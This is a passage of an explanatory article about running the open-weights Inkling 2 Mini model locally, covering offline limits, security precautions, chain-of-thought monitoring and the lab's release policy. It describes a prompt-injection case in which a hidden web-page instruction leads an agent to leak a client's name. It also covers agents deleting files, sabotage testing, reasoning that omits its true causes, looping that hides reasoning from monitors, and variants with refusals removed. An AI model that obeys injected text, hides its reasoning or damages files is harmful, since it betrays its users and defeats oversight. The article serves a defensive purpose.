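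The evidence for the effect of looping comes from the lab's own model and tests. The claim about parameter count is harder to check because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, as two larger Inkling models do. The share of correct attempts is calculated from Artificial Analysis's test results.

| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 276 billion | 594 billion |
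| Questions attempted | 77% | 53% |
| Questions answered correctly | 32% | 34% |
| Correct share of attempts | 42% | 64% |
| Hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |

The newer model has more than twice as many parameters but answered only 2 percentage points more questions correctly. It also attempted far fewer, so it probably missed some it would have guessed correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Its large fall shows that training can make a model more likely to decline questions it would get wrong, even if the training adds few facts.

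The Mini has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Inkling 2 Small, and the lab describes its AA-Omniscience score as in line with other models of its size. If size matters as much as the lab says, the Mini should know noticeably less than Inkling 2 Small, which answered only a third of these difficult questions correctly. About a third of the answers Inkling 2 Small attempted were not correct. Without a connection, such as on a plane, a user can't look up a doubtful answer to tell a confident mistake from a correct fact.

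### What search normally adds

The lab says the Mini makes up for its knowledge gap by using search and tools efficiently. It leads open-weights models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test how well a model finds information on the web, and on MCP Atlas, which tests how well it uses outside tools. It is also strong on knowledge-work tests that include search.

A web search is a tool call like any other. The agent adds the search results to the context, then the text of any page the model chooses to read. The answer may then be in the prompt, where the model can reason about it. Search turns a question about stored facts into a task of finding and combining information, which is the kind of task the loop improves.

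Without a connection, the model can still plan a sensible search, but the agent can't send the query, so the model gets an error message instead of a page. A BrowseComp score therefore doesn't apply to Mini offline. The MCP Atlas score may still partly apply, since some tools, such as a database on the laptop, work without the internet.

With a connection, the Mini can run on a MacBook and still use web search, which makes its knowledge gap much easier to manage. The model's calculations stay on the laptop, but the queries go to the search service. Someone who runs the model locally to keep a project confidential has to decide which queries may leave the machine, since one could include, for example, an error message with a customer's name in it.

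### Which tasks still work

Ollama lists the Mini's intended uses as coding, computer use, visual design and finance. How well each works offline depends on where the information it needs is stored.

| Task | Without a connection |
|---|---|
| Writing a small program with a language's standard functions | works |
| Fixing a project whose libraries are installed | works, and the model can run the tests |
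| Adding a library that isn't on the laptop | the download fails |
| Using a library that changed after the model's training | works less well, unless its code or documentation is on the laptop |
| Summarising or comparing local documents | works, within the context limit |
| Improving the layout of a page from a screenshot | works |
| Operating programs on the laptop | works, but websites don't load |
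| Finding errors in a local budget | works |
| Valuing shares at today's prices | needs current data |
| Answering questions about recent events or obscure facts | unreliable |

Losing the connection affects self-contained code least because the computer can check it. If the model calls a function with the wrong number of arguments, the program stops with an error, and the model can correct the mistake. For the same reason, DeepSWE is a better guide to offline use than BrowseComp. Benchmarks of this kind also provide the project's code and usually its libraries, so the model already has most of what it needs.

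The model can get function names wrong in unfamiliar libraries because it writes them partly from memory. If a library renamed `load_file` to `open_file` after the Mini's training, the model will probably write the old name. With a connection, the agent could look up the current documentation. Offline, it can run the program, get an error that `load_file` doesn't exist, and search the installed library for similar names. The task still succeeds, but if the fix takes 2,000 extra tokens, the user waits about 43 seconds longer at 46 tokens per second.

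A function that keeps its name but behaves differently causes a worse problem. For example, a new version might return times in UTC where the old one used local time, so the program runs without an error but gives wrong results. The model will detect the change only if it reads the library's code or if the project has a test for that case. If a library isn't installed, the model has no code to read and may call plausible functions that don't exist.

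Local documents suit the Mini, as GraphWalks and MRCR do, because the facts are in the prompt. A 32 GB Mac has room for perhaps 50,000 tokens, or about 75 pages of 500 words, which an M3 Max would read in just under a minute. Comparing two contracts or finding a decision in the minutes of several meetings is therefore a reasonable offline task. Checking whether a contract clause is still legal is not a reasonable offline task, because the law may have changed and the model may never have learned the relevant rule.

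A single finance request can combine a task the Mini can do offline with one that needs a connection. The Mini can calculate the monthly payment on a loan if the user supplies the interest rate. If the user asks for the payment at current rates, the answer may be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the model has to take the rate from its training data. It is safer to put such figures in the prompt and tell the model not to supply any from memory.

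### Preparing for a flight

Much of the loss is avoidable for someone who knows in advance what they will work on:

- Install the project's libraries, then turn off Wi-Fi and run its tests. This reveals anything that the project still downloads when it starts.
- Save the documentation for those libraries in the project folder, preferably as plain text, so that a coding agent can search it.
- Load the model once with Wi-Fi off and complete a small task in the same agent. A failed tool call is much easier to fix before takeoff.
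- Turn off web tools in the agent's settings. Otherwise the model may waste time on searches that can't succeed.
- For general facts, download a copy of Wikipedia and a program that can search it. Without pictures, the English edition takes up tens of gigabytes.

Searching local files can replace a web search if the files contain the answer. The Mini's skill at choosing queries should help here too, though its published search scores only measure web search. Ten pages of documentation use about 7,000 tokens, a large share of the context available on a 32 GB Mac, so it's better to have the agent search for the relevant passage than to load a whole manual.

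## What changes when the user is the only overseer

A company that hosts a model can monitor it for misuse, filter its inputs and outputs, fix a fault for every customer at once, and switch the model off if necessary. Someone who downloads Inkling 2 Mini has to do the monitoring, filtering and fixing themselves, and nobody can switch off every copy. But their prompts and files can stay on their own machine, and the model doesn't change unless they change it.

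| Job | Hosted model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing misuse or a misbehaving agent | the company can check requests and replies | only the user can, if they keep logs |
| Filtering prompts and replies | the company can run separate filters | the user has to install one |
| Fixing a fault | one update reaches everyone | each owner has to hear of the fix and install it |
| Withdrawing the model | the company switches it off | downloaded copies keep working |

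Suppose someone discovers that hiding a certain sentence in a web page makes the Mini run whatever command comes after it. A hosting company could block that sentence within hours, and most customers would never hear of it. The owner of a local copy has to learn about the problem, then add a filter, update the agent program or download a retrained model.

Filters matter because a model's own refusals are unreliable. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small, an older model related to the Mini, sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or phrased as role-play. The lab advises developers to add a separate filter to that model, such as Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify prompts and replies. A Llama Guard with 8 billion weights takes about 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, which is nearly all the memory a 32 GB Mac has for context,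 even with the higher graphics limit. A version with 1 billion weights is also available. Someone working alone rarely needs to filter their own questions, but a shop that uses the Mini for customer chat needs a filter because strangers write the prompts.

### What the user gains

With a local model, a lawyer can compare two confidential contracts without sending either to another company. No provider has a copy that hackers could steal or a court could demand.

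The owner also decides when the model changes. A hosting company can replace a model under the same name, and the new one may handle the same task differently. Someone who tested the Mini on their invoices in November can expect the same performance a year later, as long as they keep the same file, engine and settings.

Many hosted services show only a summary of the chain of thought, but a local engine returns all of it, and the owner can save it. An average Intelligence Index task uses 152,000 tokens, which makes a log of about 0.6 MB at roughly four characters per token.

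Open weights also let outsiders study the model. A researcher can record its internal state after each of the three passes, or repeat Thinking Machines' safety tests. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker platform for safety research on open-weights models. Anthropic doesn't publish such models, but in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, calls them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

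### Local is not the same as isolated

A local model can still send data out, because the agent carries out the model's tool calls, including web searches and emails. Ollama can connect the Mini to OpenClaw with one command, and a personal assistant like this is useful largely because it reads and sends messages.

Data can leak without any mistake by the user. For example, an agent that can read client files and open web pages might load a page with a hidden instruction to find the newest client file and then open a certain web address with the client's name added at the end. Models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from other text they read, so the Mini may comply, and the name will then appear in the server records of whoever runs that address. The attack fails if the agent can't read private files, never reads text from strangers, or has no way to send data out.

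Turning off Wi-Fi is the simplest way to isolate the model. For work that needs a connection, the user can split the job into two sessions and give web tools to one and private files to the other. Some agent programs also send usage reports to their makers. A firewall that requires approval for outgoing connections will reveal this, but the one built into macOS only blocks incoming ones, so a Mac owner needs a separate program such as LuLu.

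### Protecting files

An agent can also do damage without a network. Thinking Machines Lab warns in the Mini's model card that tool use can delete or overwrite files without confirmation. This can happen without any bad intent. For example, if a folder of old results causes a build error, the model may try `rm -r results`, which deletes the folder immediately instead of moving it to the Trash.

The ordinary precautions for coding agents apply here:

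- Give the agent access to one folder only. The most dependable way is a container, a closed-off environment with its own view of the disk. `docker run -it --rm -v "$PWD":/work -w /work`, followed by the name of an image that contains the agent, shows it only the current folder. Containers on a Mac generally can't use the graphics processor, so the engine stays outside and only the agent runs inside.
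- Require approval before the agent deletes or overwrites files, installs software or connects to the network. Agents differ in what they ask about by default.
- Make a backup before each session, and keep it outside the agent's folder. A Git commit is convenient, but Git restores only the files it tracks, and an agent with access to the folder can delete Git's history as well.
- Let the model's server accept only local connections.

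Approving each command protects the user less than it seems. `python cleanup.py` looks harmless, but approving it lets everything in the script run, and the model may have just written that script. People also stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. A container's limits apply whatever the user approves, although files in the shared folder are still at risk.

Unsloth's example command keeps the server local by using the address 127.0.0.1. Changing this to 0.0.0.0 opens the server to every device on the network, which in a hotel includes other guests' laptops. Other people could then use the model and slow it down for its owner, because llama.cpp doesn't require a password unless the owner sets one with `--api-key`. To reach a DGX Spark from a laptop without this risk, the owner can run `ssh -L 8080:127.0.0.1:8080 user@spark` on the laptop, where `user@spark` is the login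 for the Spark. This gives the laptop an encrypted connection to the server while keeping the server closed to the rest of the network.

### Reading a looped model's reasoning

By reading the chain of thought, the user can see what an agent is about to do before it acts. In tests reported in OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone. The paper describes most models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and cautions that changes in training could make their reasoning less informative.

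This kind of monitoring works because models have to write things down. A transformer performs a limited number of steps per token, so it can't finish a long calculation within a single token. It writes an intermediate result, which becomes part of the context, and continues from there. A loop adds steps per token, so the model can get further before it has to write anything, and a reader sees less of the process. Thinking Machines Lab raised this problem when it announced the Mini, and Constantin describes it as a trade-off.

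To measure the effect, the lab used its research model with an adjustable number of loops, which it released alongside the Mini.

| Test of the research model | Result as passes increased |
|---|---|
| Length of task it can do without written reasoning | rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 with three |
| Benchmark of step-by-step reasoning | kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training |
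| Length of the chain of thought | became shorter |
| Legibility of the chain of thought | stayed legible |
| Sabotage while working as an agent | no upward trend |

The seconds in the first row are human time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the safety research group Redwood Research, explains how the group calculates such figures. Redwood finds out how long people need to answer each question in a set with a calculator, paper and pencil. The model has to answer the same questions without writing any reasoning. Its time horizon is the human time at which it is expected to get half of the questions right. An AI model estimated some of Redwood's human times, so horizons of this kind are approximate.

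Tripling the passes therefore made the horizon 2.3 times as long. Even so, 37 seconds is much shorter than a programming task, and a plan with many steps would probably still have to appear in the text. But many harmful actions need no plan. The model can choose the wrong folder to delete in a single step, and the chain of thought may contain no sign of the error.

A developer can fit more steps into a token by adding layers as well as by looping. The Mini's 48 layer applications fall between the 42 layers of Inkling-Small and the 66 of the first Inkling, neither of which loops. The Mini is the lab's first looped release, according to TrustList. It can therefore probably do about as much hidden reasoning as an ordinary model of that depth, or less, because its extra passes reuse the same weights. Future models are a greater concern because adding passes is much easier than adding layers,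 and the research model was still improving at ten passes.

The lab's results are mildly encouraging for someone who reads the Mini's reasoning, since they give no sign that looping makes the text unreadable or sabotage more common. But a model can still write clear reasoning that leaves out the real reason for an action. An owner can check for this by adding a wrong hint to a question, such as "a colleague thinks the answer is 12". If the model answers 12 without mentioning the colleague in its chain of thought, it has left out something that probably influenced the answer.

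The sabotage result shows only whether sabotage increases with the number of passes, not how often it happens. A model that sabotaged 5 percent of its tasks at every number of passes would show no increase, but it would still be unsafe to trust with a user's files.

The lab measured these figures on the research model, not the Mini, because changing the number of passes within one model allows a cleaner comparison. The Mini always makes three passes, and its training included pruning and a trillion tokens of healing, so its time horizon could be well above or below 37 seconds. More passes shortened the research model's reasoning, but a looped model's reasoning isn't necessarily short. Artificial Analysis found that the Mini writes more than Qwen3.8 27B, which has no loop.

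A user can't realistically read everything Mini writes. It produces about 114,000 words on an average Intelligence Index task, which would take more than seven hours to read at 250 words per minute. The user can instead read the latest reasoning before approving a risky command, and search the saved log afterwards for words such as "delete" or "password". A DGX Spark also has room for a second model that reads the log and flags suspicious steps, though that model will miss some.

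### How the lab decides what to release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the lab has to test it beforehand. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines considers what the model could do in the wrong hands, including with its safeguards removed, and whether the people who would have to defend against misuse are ready. The lab then aims for the most open option that the evidence supports. Less open options than publishing the weights include monitored access through the lab's servers, fine-tuning on those servers, and early access for vetted defenders.

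Thinking Machines Lab followed this approach with Inkling 2 Small but published the Mini's weights immediately. The policy leaves room for this if a model adds little risk to what is already available, which is the main standard the lab applied to its first two models. It ran its own tests on them, fine-tuned them to find their worst-case abilities and brought in four outside organisations:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
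- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tried to get help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weights models. This standard is weak because each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of releases could each add little risk but together lead to a model that the lab would have refused to publish at the start. The baseline is already high in some areas. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weights models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

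The lab accepts that the comparison isn't sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. That question matters more for the Mini because it runs on a laptop, while Inkling-Small needs at least 180 GB of video memory.

According to TrustList, the Mini's model card reports safety tests that the lab ran internally. Inkling-Small's card gives an example of such results. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, Inkling-Small handled 71.6 percent of the adversarial prompts safely and answered 96.9 percent of similar but harmless ones. The other open-weights models in the comparison, apart from the first Inkling, scored between 32.0 and 86.3 percent on the adversarial prompts. Inkling-Small failed to handle more than a quarter of these prompts safely, which is why the lab recommends outside filters.

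Inkling-Small's results can't substitute for the Mini's. The Mini has about a tenth as many parameters but is nearly as good at coding, scoring 79.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified against 80.2 percent. It scores higher on MCP Atlas, which tests tool use, with 82.7 percent against about 79 percent. Its small size is therefore no reassurance about risks that depend on skilled tool use, such as hacking. It probably does reduce risks that depend on specialist knowledge, such as biological weapons, because the Mini stores fewer facts.

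### Converted and modified files

The lab's safety results apply to its official 20 GB checkpoint. Converting the checkpoint slightly changes its token probabilities, which can affect refusals because a reply that begins with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal. In Unsloth's smallest file, the most likely token differs from the reference's at about one position in ten, so the file may refuse more or fewer requests than the original. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it does.

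Versions of the Mini with its refusals removed appeared within days of the release. To prepare for such changes, the lab used variants of Inkling-Small with suppressed refusals to estimate what that model could do without safeguards. Once weights are public, refusals mainly stop casual misuse, and a determined user is limited only by the model's capabilities.

Other modifications affect how well the user can monitor the model. Caveman's variant writes shorter reasoning, so its user has less to check, and accuracy tests can't show whether the remaining text still includes the reasons for an action.

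Someone who wants the model the lab tested should download it from the lab's own Hugging Face page. On a Mac, `shasum -a 256` followed by the file name calculates any download's checksum, which the user can compare with the one on the publisher's page. A match proves that the file is the one the publisher uploaded, but not that the publisher left the model unchanged. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, which adds text around every message. Someone could republish the original weights with hidden instructions in the template. With the llama.cpp option `--chat-template-file`, the user can replace the template with a copy from a source they trust.
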